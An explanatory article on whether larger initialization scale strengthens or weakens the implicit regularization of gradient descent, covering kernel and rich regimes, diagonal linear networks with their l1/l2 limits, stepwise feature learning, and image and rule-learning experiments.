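# Initialization scale and the implicit regularization of gradient descent: does a larger scale regularize more or less?

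## What scale and implicit regularization mean

A neural network usually has more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples exactly, but some predict new data well and others badly. Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these settings rather than others, with no penalty term added to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The size of the initial weights affects this tendency, and published results seem to conflict on whether larger initial weights strengthen or weaken it.

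### A regression with too few equations

The effect already appears in linear regression with fewer equations than unknowns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses one equation in two unknowns, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Every point on that line, such as (1, 0), (0, 1/2) or (−99, 50), is an interpolating solution, meaning it fits every training example exactly.

Gradient descent finds one of these points by repeatedly replacing x with x − h∇L(x), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L and h is the learning rate. For the squared loss ½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)², the gradient is the current error times the vector (1, 2), so every step is parallel to (1, 2). Starting from the origin, gradient descent can therefore reach only one solution, (1/5, 2/5), which is also the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

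The same thing happens with any number of equations Ax = b, provided that they have a solution and gradient descent converges. The gradient Aᵀ(Ax − b) is a combination of the rows of A, so gradient descent never moves in directions perpendicular to all the rows. The shortest solution has no component in these directions, because such a component would add length without changing the fit. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖x‖² to the loss, approaches the same solution as λ shrinks to zero. In gradient descent, the preference for the shortest solution comes from the algorithm rather than an added penalty, which is why the survey *Deep learning* (2021) calls it implicit.

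When gradient descent starts at a point other than zero, it converges to the solution closest to that point. If it starts at α(1, 1) in Zhao's example, it ends at (1/5, 2/5) + α(2/5, −1/5), which is (3/5, 1/5) for α = 1 and (4.2, −1.6) for α = 10. The equation does not constrain the direction (2, −1), so training leaves the starting point's component in that direction unchanged. An arbitrary starting point therefore leads to an arbitrary solution, which *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) warns may perform poorly on new data unless an explicit penalty compensates.

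In plain linear regression, a smaller initial scale regularizes more. But which solution is preferred depends on the whole procedure. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) points out that coordinate descent, which changes one unknown at a time, might reach another solution of the same equations. So might gradient descent on a rewritten version of the problem. If each unknown is the square of a trained weight, and the weights start out tiny and equal, gradient descent on Zhao's equation approaches (0, 1/2) instead. Neural networks also multiply weights together, and in such models the initial scale does more than leave a residue.

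Most theory about the initial scale replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the learning rate goes to zero. The weights w then follow a smooth path, dw/dt = −∇L(w). This makes the mathematics much easier but leaves out any effects of large steps.

### Four things that papers call scale

The word "scale" refers to at least four quantities in this literature. The first is the size of the initial weights. Theorists fix a starting direction w₀ and begin training at αw₀, so that α, the initialization scale, multiplies every weight. Experimenters more often set σ, the standard deviation of the distribution from which they draw the weights. The second is a constant s that multiplies the network's output f(w, x), so that the prediction on input x is s·f(w, x). The third is the learning rate h. The fourth is the number of parameters, usually varied through the network's width, which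 is the number of units in each layer.

A theorem about one of these does not automatically apply to another, though in some models one can be converted exactly into another. Within the first of these, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, separate the absolute scale of the initial weights from the relative scale, the difference in size between one layer and the next, which can vary between networks with the same absolute scale.

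The exchange rate between initial weights and output multiplier comes from homogeneity. A model is homogeneous of degree D if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power D:

f(cw, x) = cᴰ f(w, x).

Linear regression has D = 1. A network of D layers has degree D if it has no additive constants (biases) and its units are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. Each layer contributes one factor of c.

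For such a model, if w = αu, then u starts at w₀ whatever α is. The prediction becomes αᴰf(u, x), which is the original network with an output multiplier s = αᴰ. By the chain rule, gradient flow on w moves u along the same path as gradient flow on this rescaled network, but at a different speed, so the endpoint is also the same. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) use this equivalence in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* to apply results about output multipliers to initial weights.

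With a finite learning rate, the exchange also changes the step size, because a step of size h on w is a step of size h/α² on u. Enlarging the initial weights without changing the learning rate therefore both multiplies the output and shortens the effective step. Many practical networks have biases or normalization layers that make them non-homogeneous, so the equivalence is at best a guide for them.

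### The tangent kernel

To see what α does inside a network, it helps to replace the network by a straight-line approximation at its starting point. For weights near w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in w. It amounts to a linear regression in which the vector ∇f(w₀, x) takes the place of the raw input. These vectors are the features of the linearized model, and they stay fixed.

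The tangent kernel is the table of inner products between features, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′). An entry is large when a step that changes the prediction on x also changes the prediction on x′. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the vector z of predictions on the training set follows dz/dt = −K(z − y), where y is the vector of correct answers. Errors shrink faster along eigenvectors of K with larger eigenvalues.

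If the approximation stays accurate until training ends, everything from the regression example carries over, and the network converges to the interpolating solution nearest its initialization. Distance is measured using fixed features that depend on the architecture and random initialization, not on the training data. The open question is when the approximation stays accurate, since a real network's gradient changes as its weights move.

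### Why large weights barely move and small ones must

A model with two weights, u and v, and output u² − v² shows the effect of initialization scale. Both weights start at α, so the output starts at zero, and the single training target is 1. Gradient flow keeps uv equal to α², which together with u² − v² = 1 determines the final weights.

With α = 10, fitting the data changes u and v by only a quarter of one percent, with u going from 10 to about 10.025 and v from 10 to about 9.975. The gradient with respect to u, which is 2u, hardly changes either (20 to 20.05), so the linearized model is very accurate. With α = 0.01, u has to grow a hundredfold, to almost exactly 1, while v shrinks a hundredfold. The gradient with respect to u grows from 0.02 to about 2, so the linearized model is no longer accurate.

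The same reasoning applies to homogeneous models in general. At scale α the gradient of the output has size of order αᴰ⁻¹, so moving the output by a fixed amount takes a displacement of order 1/αᴰ⁻¹. Since the weights have size α, their relative change is of order 1/αᴰ. For D of 2 or more, the features change by a similar fraction. (For D = 1 they never change, and linear regression is its own linearization.) Training speed also matters. Woodworth and colleagues note that the tangent kernel at the start grows as α²⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾, so a network with large initial weights fits its data quickly and stops before its features have changed much.

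Most of the literature focuses on the two resulting regimes. In the kernel (or lazy) regime, the weights barely move relative to their size, and the network acts as a linear model on fixed features. In the rich (or feature-learning) regime, the network's internal features adapt to the data. Networks can also fall anywhere on a continuum between the two.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that the kernel regime has little to do with neural networks as such. Their criterion for the squared loss is that the quantity

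κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖f″(w₀)‖ / ‖f′(w₀)‖²

be much smaller than 1, where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Roughly, κ compares how much the features would change with how much the model needs to learn. Putting a multiplier s on the output divides κ by s, as long as the initial error stays bounded. Almost any smooth model will do. If its output is zero at the start, then over a fixed stretch of training the weights move a distance of order 1/s, and they stay within order 1/s² of the path that the linearized model would take. For large s the gap between the two paths is thus tiny even compared with the small movement itself.

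### Centred initialization

The condition on the initial error is restrictive because an ordinary random network does not output zero. Multiplying its output by s makes the initial error grow with s, which cancels the gain, so κ need not shrink. Also, as in the regression example, a network in the kernel regime ends at the fitting function nearest to the one it started from, so a large random initial function leaves a large random residue wherever the training data do not correct it. Simply enlarging the weights in an experiment could worsen predictions for this reason alone, which would not be evidence about features.

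Centred initialization, which sets the output to zero at the start, removes both problems. Chizat and colleagues used two methods. The first subtracts the initial function, training f(w, x) − f(w₀, x), which leaves the initial features unchanged. The second builds the network from two identical halves whose outputs have opposite signs, so they cancel until training makes the halves differ. The two-weight model u² − v² is the smallest case of the second method. Setting all weights to zero would also give zero output, but in networks of two or more layers the gradient would be zero too, so training would never begin.

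Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that centring is artificial. It keeps the final output at zero while the signals inside the network still blow up as α grows, and nobody trains realistic models that way. Centring is useful because it separates the effect of the regime from that of the residue.

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 50 hidden units on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, with answers generated by a three-unit network. The test error rose as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linearized model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a widened convolutional network (VGG-11) reached 89.7% test accuracy when trained normally and 61.7% with an output multiplier of ten million. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

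In the photograph experiments, the linearized networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own *training* images correctly. Their tangent kernels had many very small eigenvalues, and training along the corresponding directions was too slow for the networks to reach an interpolating solution. The gap shows that good image classifiers do not work in the kernel regime, but it is weak evidence about which of several perfect fits training would reach at a larger scale.

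### Width as a form of scale

Widening a network can also push it into the kernel regime, even if the individual weights are no larger. When many units contribute to a change in the output, each needs to move only a little. For two-layer networks of m units with centred random weights and an output multiplier s, Chizat and colleagues bounded the typical κ by a constant times 1/√m + 1/(ms). With the common choice s = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as m grows, and the features become fixed in the limit. With s = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the features can keep changing however wide the network becomes. The regime therefore depends on how the other scales change with width.

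Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting free settings. A wide three-layer linear network has nine, including the initial weight size and effective learning rate of each layer. Requiring that training be stable, that it progress at a rate independent of width, and that every layer contribute removes six of them. Keeping the internal signals at a normal size removes two more. The remaining setting, which Karkada calls richness, ranges from the kernel regime to full feature learning. The derivation is informal and concerns behaviour near the start of training, but it explains why papers that vary quite different settings so often describe the same transition.

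### The puzzle

Some results seem to show more regularization at larger initial weights or larger learning rates. Regularization would be expected to weaken as scale grows if small initial weights lead to feature learning and large ones keep features fixed. There are three positions on how to interpret this apparent conflict.

One answer is that a smaller scale regularizes more, because networks with small initial weights tend towards simple solutions. For a simple class of models, Woodworth and colleagues derived sparse solutions, which have few nonzero coefficients. A second answer is that a larger scale regularizes more. Larger initial weights can produce smoother functions, and *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) explains that large steps let gradient descent settle only where the loss surface is not too sharply curved. A third answer is that ordinary training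 erases the effect of scale. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues found that test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across initial scales at a low learning rate, but did not vary under a well-tuned standard recipe.

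## Why smaller initial weights favour simpler solutions

The best theoretical case for the first position comes from a model that can be solved completely. It is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares,

β_i = w₊,ᵢ² − w₋,ᵢ²,

and every weight starts at α. This is the two-weight model u² − v² from the previous section, repeated once for each coefficient. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network, because each input connects only to its own hidden units. It can express exactly the functions that ordinary linear regression can, and its coefficients all start at zero whatever α is. If α changes the final coefficients, the cause must lie in how gradient flow moves the weights.

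### The penalty that gradient flow minimizes

Woodworth and colleagues found the exact function that gradient flow minimizes in this model. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one example per row, so that an interpolating solution satisfies Xβ = y. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights is

dw₊,ᵢ/dt = −2g_i w₊,ᵢ and dw₋,ᵢ/dt = 2g_i w₋,ᵢ.

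Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, like money earning compound interest, so the solutions are exponentials. If G_i is the integral of g_i over the whole of training, the final weights are α·exp(−2G_i) and α·exp(2G_i). Squaring and subtracting gives

β_i = α²(exp(−4G_i) − exp(4G_i)) = 2α² sinh(−4G_i).

Finding G_i itself would mean running the training, but its form is enough. For the squared loss, the vector g is at every moment a combination of the rows of X, just as in plain regression, and a sum of such combinations over time is another one. So −4G equals Xᵀν for some vector ν with one entry per training example, and

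arcsinh(β_i / 2α²) = (Xᵀν)_i.

This has the same form as the condition for a constrained minimum. When β minimizes a smooth function Q among the solutions of Xβ = y, the gradient of Q at β must be a combination of the rows of X. Otherwise, some movement along the set of solutions would lower Q further. The trained coefficients meet this condition if the derivative of Q with respect to β_i is arcsinh(β_i/2α²). Integrating that derivative gives

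Q(β) = α² Σ q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Because arcsinh is increasing, Q is strictly convex, so only one interpolating solution can satisfy the condition. Therefore, if gradient flow ends at an interpolating solution, it is the one with the smallest Q.

The initialization scale determines the shape of Q. When α is large, the ratios z = β_i/α² are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q is close to Σβ_i²/(4α²). Gradient flow then picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares (the smallest ℓ2 norm), as the kernel regime would predict. When α is small, the ratios are huge and q(z) is close to |z|(log|z| − 1), which gives

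Q(β) ≈ log(1/α²) Σ|β_i| + Σ|β_i|(log|β_i| − 1).

Only the first term grows as α shrinks. In the limit, gradient flow converges to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). Statisticians have long minimized this norm on purpose to find sparse solutions. Minimizing a sum of squares favours spreading, because two coefficients of 1/2 have a sum of squares of 1/2, while a single coefficient of 1 has a sum of squares of 1. The ℓ1 norm is 1 in both cases, so spreading has no advantage in itself.

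In plain regression, gradient flow ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. Woodworth and colleagues showed that the same rule, with distance measured between weights, predicts the correct solution here in the limits of small and large initialization, but not in between.

### An example with two coefficients

Take a single training example with input x = (1, 2) and target 2, so that the interpolating solutions are the points where β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. There is only one example, so ν is a single number, and

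β₁ = 2α² sinh(ν), β₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν).

Substituting these into the equation fixes ν for each α.

| α | ν | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit of large α | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| limit of small α | ∞ | 0 | 1 |

At α = 1 the weights need to grow only a little, so ν is small, sinh(ν) is nearly ν, and the coefficients have the same 1:2 ratio as the inputs. At α = 0.01 the weights have to grow much more, and compounding dominates. The positive weight behind β₂ grows a hundredfold, to about 1, while the one behind β₁ grows only tenfold, to about 0.1. Squaring these weights gives coefficients that differ by a factor of a hundred, although the inputs differ only by a factor of two.

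### What sparsity buys

This matters a great deal when the true coefficients are sparse. Woodworth and colleagues considered random inputs with d independent normal entries, and slightly noisy targets that depend on only r of them. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm then gives good predictions from on the order of r log d examples, while minimizing the ℓ2 norm takes on the order of d.

The ℓ2 solution does badly with fewer examples because it is a combination of the training inputs. Without noise, it is the projection of the true coefficient vector onto the space those inputs span. A random N-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, only a fraction N/d of the vector's squared length. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them nonzero, so r log d is about 35,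 well below the number of examples. In that setting the ℓ2 solution fits the training data perfectly but keeps only about a tenth of the signal's squared length and spreads it over all 1,000 coefficients.

Smaller initial weights make training slower. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum, and weights that start closer to it take longer to leave. In the simulations of Woodworth and colleagues, the largest α that still gave good predictions became extremely small as the number of examples approached the minimum that ℓ1 needs. With slightly more examples, a much larger α worked. They concluded that one should use the largest α that still generalizes, rather than the smallest that a computer can handle.

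### How small the weights have to be

The two limits are not equally easy to reach. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the solution's squared ℓ2 norm is within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible once α exceeds

√(2(1 + ε)(1 + 2/ε)‖β₂*‖₂),

where β₂* is the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. This grows only polynomially as ε shrinks. Their guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires, among other things, that α be below exp(−d/(ε‖β₁*‖₁)), where β₁* is the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. For the two-coefficient example and a tolerance of 1%, the ℓ2 guarantee starts at α ≈ 19, whereas the ℓ1 guarantee starts at e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷.

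The approximation of Q for small α explains this asymmetry. The unwanted second term shrinks relative to the first only as 1/log(1/α²), so reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves its relative size. Woodworth and colleagues also proved that some of the difficulty of making Q behave like the ℓ1 norm is unavoidable. For example, with 10,000 coefficients, Q is proportional to the ℓ1 norm for all vectors, within a tolerance of 10%, only if α is below one in a million.

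Yet in the example α = 0.02 already brings the ℓ1 norm within 1% of its minimum. The guarantee has to cover every data set, including far less favourable ones. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, showed that how favourable a data set is depends on a number ϱ. Moving away from the ℓ1 solution in any direction that leaves the training predictions unchanged may shrink the nonzero coefficients, but it must make some of the zero coefficients grow. ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the net shrinkage to the growth, both in absolute value, and it is below 1 when the ℓ1 solution is unique. In the notation used here, they proved that the distance from the ℓ1 solution falls in proportion to α^(2(1−ϱ)), and that no faster rate is possible.

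In the example, lowering β₂ by 1 means raising β₁ by 2, so ϱ = 1/2 and the error is proportional to α. The table shows this in its 0.1 and 0.01 rows, where β₁ is almost exactly α. Changing the equation to β₁ + 1.1β₂ = 1.1 leaves the ℓ1 solution at (0, 1) but makes the two inputs nearly interchangeable. ϱ rises to about 0.91, the error falls only as α to the power 0.18, and α must be about 10⁻¹¹ to bring β₁ down to 0.01. The error therefore always falls as a power of α, but the exponent can be close to zero.

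Noise moves real problems closer to the slow case. Matt and Stöger estimated 300 coefficients, five of them nonzero, from 60 examples. When the targets are noisy, the ℓ1 solution needs many more than five nonzero coefficients to fit the data exactly, and ϱ comes close to 1. At 3% noise, the two-layer model had not matched the accuracy of ℓ1 minimization even when its squared initial weights were 10⁻⁷.

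### Depth hastens the transition

A diagonal network of depth D replaces the squares with D-th powers, β_i = w₊,ᵢᴰ − w₋,ᵢᴰ. Its weights grow at a rate proportional to their size to the power D − 1. For D ≥ 3 this growth is faster than exponential, so a weight that gets ahead outgrows the rest more sharply than it does with squares. Woodworth and colleagues derived the function that gradient flow minimizes at each depth and found the same two limits, ℓ2 for large α and ℓ1 for small α, but for D ≥ 3 a polynomially small α is enough to reach the ℓ1 limit.

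Matt and Stöger proved that the error at these depths is proportional to αᴰ for any ϱ, although the constant of proportionality grows with ϱ. *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) earlier reported the same rate in numerical tests. In the two-coefficient example with αᴰ set to 0.0001, the unwanted coefficient β₁ ends at 0.010 for two layers and at 0.0007 for three. Networks of three or more layers also matched ℓ1 minimization with larger initial weights in the noisy simulations.

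Under gradient flow with the squared loss, greater depth makes the ℓ1 solution easier to reach but does not change it. This is surprising because an explicit penalty on the sum of squared weights would favour sparsity more strongly as depth increased. At depth D, such a penalty amounts to penalizing Σ|β_i|^(2/D).

### Low-rank matrices and the effect of width

The matrix counterpart of a sparse vector is a low-rank matrix, which has few nonzero singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions). The counterpart of the ℓ1 norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Suppose that a d × d matrix M is the product UVᵀ of two trained matrices with k columns each, where k is at least d and serves as the width. Each training example gives one linear measurement of M. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if the measurement matrices commute, meaning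 that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result, gradient flow on a very wide model minimizes the same function Q as before, applied to the singular values of M.

Most measurements of practical interest do not commute. In matrix completion, for example, each measurement gives a single entry of M, and the task is to fill in the rest. Woodworth and colleagues tried this with 10 × 10 rank-one matrices, revealing 60 entries. From small initial weights, gradient descent found a matrix with almost the smallest possible nuclear norm. From large ones, it fitted the 60 entries but left the other 40 at their random starting values. A small nuclear norm is useful because minimizing it can recover a d × d matrix of rank r from roughly d^1.2·r entries, up to logarithmic factors. In the kernel regime, recovery takes on the order of d² entries, which is nearly the whole matrix.

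The outcome switched where α²k was about 1, with α now the standard deviation of the initial entries. An entry of UVᵀ is a sum of k products with random signs, which partly cancel, so its initial size is about α²√k. How fast gradient flow changes M depends instead on UUᵀ and VVᵀ, whose diagonal entries are sums of k squares and have size α²k. At width k = 10,000 with α² = 0.001, the model's initial output entries are only about 0.1, yet α²k is 10 and the model is in the kernel regime. The model stays in the rich regime only if α² is well below 1/k.

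### Balance between layers

So far both layers have started at the same size. Azulay and colleagues let them differ, writing each coefficient as β_i = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋, where both u's start at size u and both v's at size v. They found that the function that gradient flow minimizes depends on the starting sizes only through u² + v², so the initial product uv is not enough to determine the regime.

Starting both layers at 0.1 gives a product of 0.01 and a sum of squares of 0.02. Starting one layer at 0.01 and the other at 1 gives the same product, but a sum of squares fifty times as large. This unbalanced network reaches the same solution as a balanced one whose weights all start at about 0.71, so in the two-coefficient example β₁ ≈ 0.38 instead of 0.10. This happens because the large layer changes little relative to its size, so training the small layer is close to ordinary linear regression on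 fixed features.

Azulay and colleagues summarize this with a shape parameter s = (v − u)/(v + u). The ratio uv/(1 − s²) determines the training regime, and for a given uv it is smallest when the layers are balanced (s = 0). In their sparse regression simulations, test error stayed high for strongly unbalanced layers even at very small scales. Xavier initialization, a common scheme for choosing the size of random initial weights, is roughly balanced by construction.

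### Fully connected linear networks

The preference for sparse coefficients depends on how the network is connected. In a fully connected linear network, every input feeds every hidden unit. For two-layer networks of this kind with a single output, Azulay and colleagues proved that gradient flow from vanishing initial weights gives the solution with the smallest *ℓ2* norm. In the two-coefficient example, that solution is (0.4, 0.8), which the diagonal network reaches only from large initial weights.

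Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, extended the result to any depth L. If the layers start balanced, gradient flow minimizes

(L/(L + 1))·‖θ‖^((L+1)/L) − θ·θ₀/‖θ₀‖^((L−1)/L),

where θ is the vector of overall coefficients and θ₀ its initial value. The second term pulls the solution towards the direction in which training began. Its size is proportional to ‖θ₀‖^(1/L), so it vanishes as the initial weights shrink and leaves only the ℓ2 norm. In a ten-layer network, though, making θ₀ a hundred thousand times smaller reduces this pull only about threefold.

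The matrix results help explain the difference between diagonal and fully connected networks. A single-output linear network computes a matrix with one row, which has only one singular value, equal to its ℓ2 norm. Minimizing the nuclear norm is therefore the same as minimizing the ℓ2 norm. A diagonal network can favour solutions that use few inputs because it has a separate pathway for each input, which a fully connected network lacks.

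This weakens the general form of the first position. When a fully connected network is trained from small weights, its features change, yet it reaches a solution that a method with fixed features could also have found. Azulay and colleagues considered the word "rich" misleading for this case and proposed "anti-NTK regime" instead (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel). Small weights favour solutions that are simple for the architecture, which may or may not suit the data.

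### One feature at a time

Small initial weights also change the order in which a model learns. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a race in which each coefficient has a distance to cover and a speed. In the two-layer model, the logarithm of a weight has to rise from log α to about zero, a distance of log(1/α). It rises at a speed proportional to the correlation between the weight's input and the remaining error.

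In the two-coefficient example, the second input has twice the correlation of the first. When the second input's weight reaches 1, the first input's weight has covered half the distance on a log scale and is at √α, which is 0.1 for α = 0.01. The model then fits the data, so both weights stop growing. The unwanted coefficient β₁ is the square of the first weight, so it came out almost equal to α.

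With more data, one coefficient is rarely enough to fit the targets. After the first coefficient has grown, it quickly adjusts to fit them as well as it can alone. This changes the correlations, and the other coefficients continue from the positions they had already reached. When the next one grows, all the active coefficients adjust together, and none of them can change sign during this short period. The loss therefore stays on a long plateau, drops suddenly, and settles on another plateau. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics because each plateau lies near a saddle point of the loss.

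Pesme and Flammarion proved in 2023 that two-layer diagonal networks learn this way as α goes to zero. Zhao and colleagues later extended the proof to deeper diagonal networks with almost any initial direction, and to a wider class of two-layer models. They also cite evidence from Li and colleagues (2021) that matrix factorization from tiny weights resembles a greedy search for a low-rank matrix.

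In the two-layer model of Woodworth and colleagues, the relative sizes of the initial weights stop mattering as α goes to zero, but in networks of three or more layers they still matter because they set the distance each coefficient has to cover. Gradient flow then minimizes a *weighted* ℓ1 norm, which penalizes a coefficient less if it has a shorter distance to cover. The solution is still sparse, but it may use different inputs from the ordinary ℓ1 solution. In an example with two equations and four coefficients, the ordinary ℓ1 solution uses the third and fourth inputs, and halving the penalty on the first coefficient moves the solution to the first and fourth. With random initial weights, the features the network learns therefore depend partly on chance, however small α is.

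### From linear models to ReLU networks

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved that the same kind of stepwise learning occurs in a nonlinear network. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with balanced initial weights, trained with the squared loss on inputs of length 1 at right angles to one another.

Every hidden unit starts tiny. It quickly turns towards a combination of the not-yet-fitted examples that it responds to and whose targets have the same sign as its output weight. It then grows exponentially, and faster when those targets are larger or more numerous. The first unit to reach full size fits all of its examples at once and stops changing. The remaining units keep the growth they have already made and turn towards the examples that are still not fitted. As α goes to zero, the whole course of training converges to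 this sequence of jumps, and a short algorithm can predict their order and times without training the network. In a test with six hidden units and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times.

The resulting network is simple in that it relies on few units and has small weights. Each new unit fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n units do nearly all the fitting for n examples. If every target is 1 or −1, half the sum of squared weights ends at no more than 5(√n₊ + √n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative targets. The minimum for any interpolating solution is √n₊ + √n₋. For a network with a separate unit for each example, half the sum of squared weights would be at least n.

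The theorem holds for networks of modest width, with at least on the order of log n hidden units. Boursier and colleagues (2022) had shown that such networks reach the exact minimum, but under a condition on the initial weights that realistically holds only when the number of units is exponential in n. A later paper by Boursier and others showed that narrower networks most likely miss it. So in a network of ordinary width, vanishing initial weights lead close to the simplest solution, the one with the smallest weights, but not exactly to it.

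These results do not yet cover the networks that people use. Real inputs are not at right angles to one another, and a d-dimensional dataset can contain at most d examples that are. A small sum of squared weights also does not guarantee that a network predicts new inputs well. Both 2026 papers assume gradient flow and a vanishing α. To illustrate their theorem, Zhao and colleagues started a model at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and needed high-precision arithmetic to train it. For deeper nonlinear networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has established saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training.

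There may also be no counterpart of Q. Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir (2020) that no explicit function of the weights captures the implicit regularization of even a single ReLU neuron trained with the squared loss. The claim that smaller initial weights give simpler solutions in practical networks therefore relies on analogy with these models and on experiments.

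## Tests of small initial weights in image and language models

In an early test, *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that the initial scale can determine whether a network learns anything general. They trained two-layer networks on three small-image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). With 1,024 hidden units, the networks could fit every training image. They varied only σ for the first layer and left the second at a standard scale. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, using batches of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.01. They used no explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

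The outcome depended on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. With sine units, test accuracy fell to chance (10% for CIFAR-10) as σ grew, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Mehta and colleagues called this extreme memorization and saw it in four-layer networks too. With ReLU units, test accuracy also fell but levelled off above chance.

### Why the activation and the loss matter

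In a sine network, σ sets how finely the hidden layer distinguishes inputs. If each unit also has a random phase, the average inner product between the hidden-layer outputs for two images x and x′ is proportional to exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) before training. For two images 10 apart, this factor is 0.995 at σ = 0.01, 0.61 at σ = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at σ = 1. At the largest scale, the outputs for different images are almost perpendicular, so what the network learns from one image does not carry over to the others. Mehta and colleagues used no phases but expected similar behaviour.

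The sine results are weaker evidence about feature learning than they look, because a large σ makes the starting features much worse as well as keeping the weights close to their starting point. When the researchers froze the first layer, test accuracy still fell to chance at large σ, although these networks could no longer fit all the training images. A badly chosen learning rate does not explain the result, since the large-σ networks memorized the training images over a wide range of first-layer learning rates and stopped fitting them at the highest rates.

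ReLU networks need a different explanation. Because they are homogeneous, enlarging the first layer only enlarges the output and doesn't change the predicted class. Mehta and colleagues traced the effect to the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, converts the outputs to probabilities p. Its gradient with respect to the outputs is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the outputs start near zero, each of ten classes has a probability of about 0.1, so every picture of a cat gives nearly the same gradient, about −0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for each other class. If the outputs start very large, almost all the probability falls on one arbitrary class, which varies from one cat picture to the next. The gradient is then almost zero if that class is "cat". Otherwise it is about −1 for "cat" and +1 for the arbitrary class.

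By this account, dividing the outputs by a number that grows with σ would cancel the effect, as would enlarging the targets for the squared loss. Centred initialization removes a similar problem. Mehta and colleagues did not centre their networks, so a large random initial output may account for part of the drop with ReLU units.

To measure how far examples of a class pull the weights in the same direction, they defined gradient alignment as

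Ω = (average of ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ over pairs i ≠ j) / (average of ‖∇ℓᵢ‖)²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. They computed Ω within each class and averaged over classes. It is 1 if all the gradients are equal and 0 if they are all perpendicular, in which case a step that helps one example does nothing for the others. On all three datasets, alignment fell together with test accuracy as σ grew. A version that uses hidden-layer outputs instead of gradients was higher in convolutional networks than in two-layer ones, and lower after the researchers shuffled the labels. The correlation breaks down at very small σ, where more alignment no longer brings better test accuracy.

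Since these networks fit their training images perfectly, the differences in their test accuracy are differences in implicit regularization in the strict sense. Das and colleagues also measured a spread in test accuracy among networks that had fitted more than 99.5% of their training images. Some fully connected networks, however, do better with large initial weights.

### Tasks with a rule to find

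Researchers can agree on what a network should have learned from an artificial task with a known rule, which they can't do for photographs. They can then test the network on cases that only the rule covers.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks to tell whether exactly one of two angles lay in a chosen half of its circle, holding out a patch of angle combinations during training. Networks with small initial weights answered correctly on the patch, but those with large initial weights did not. The networks with small initial weights had learned to ignore the irrelevant coordinates, while the others still mixed all the coordinates at random.

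Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found a similar split when networks had to tell whether two symbols were the same. They varied an output multiplier instead of the initial weights, which is nearly equivalent for their two-layer ReLU network without biases. In the rich regime, networks trained on relatively few symbols could judge symbols they had never seen. In the kernel regime, networks needed many more training symbols, and the number grew at worst with the square of the symbols' dimension.

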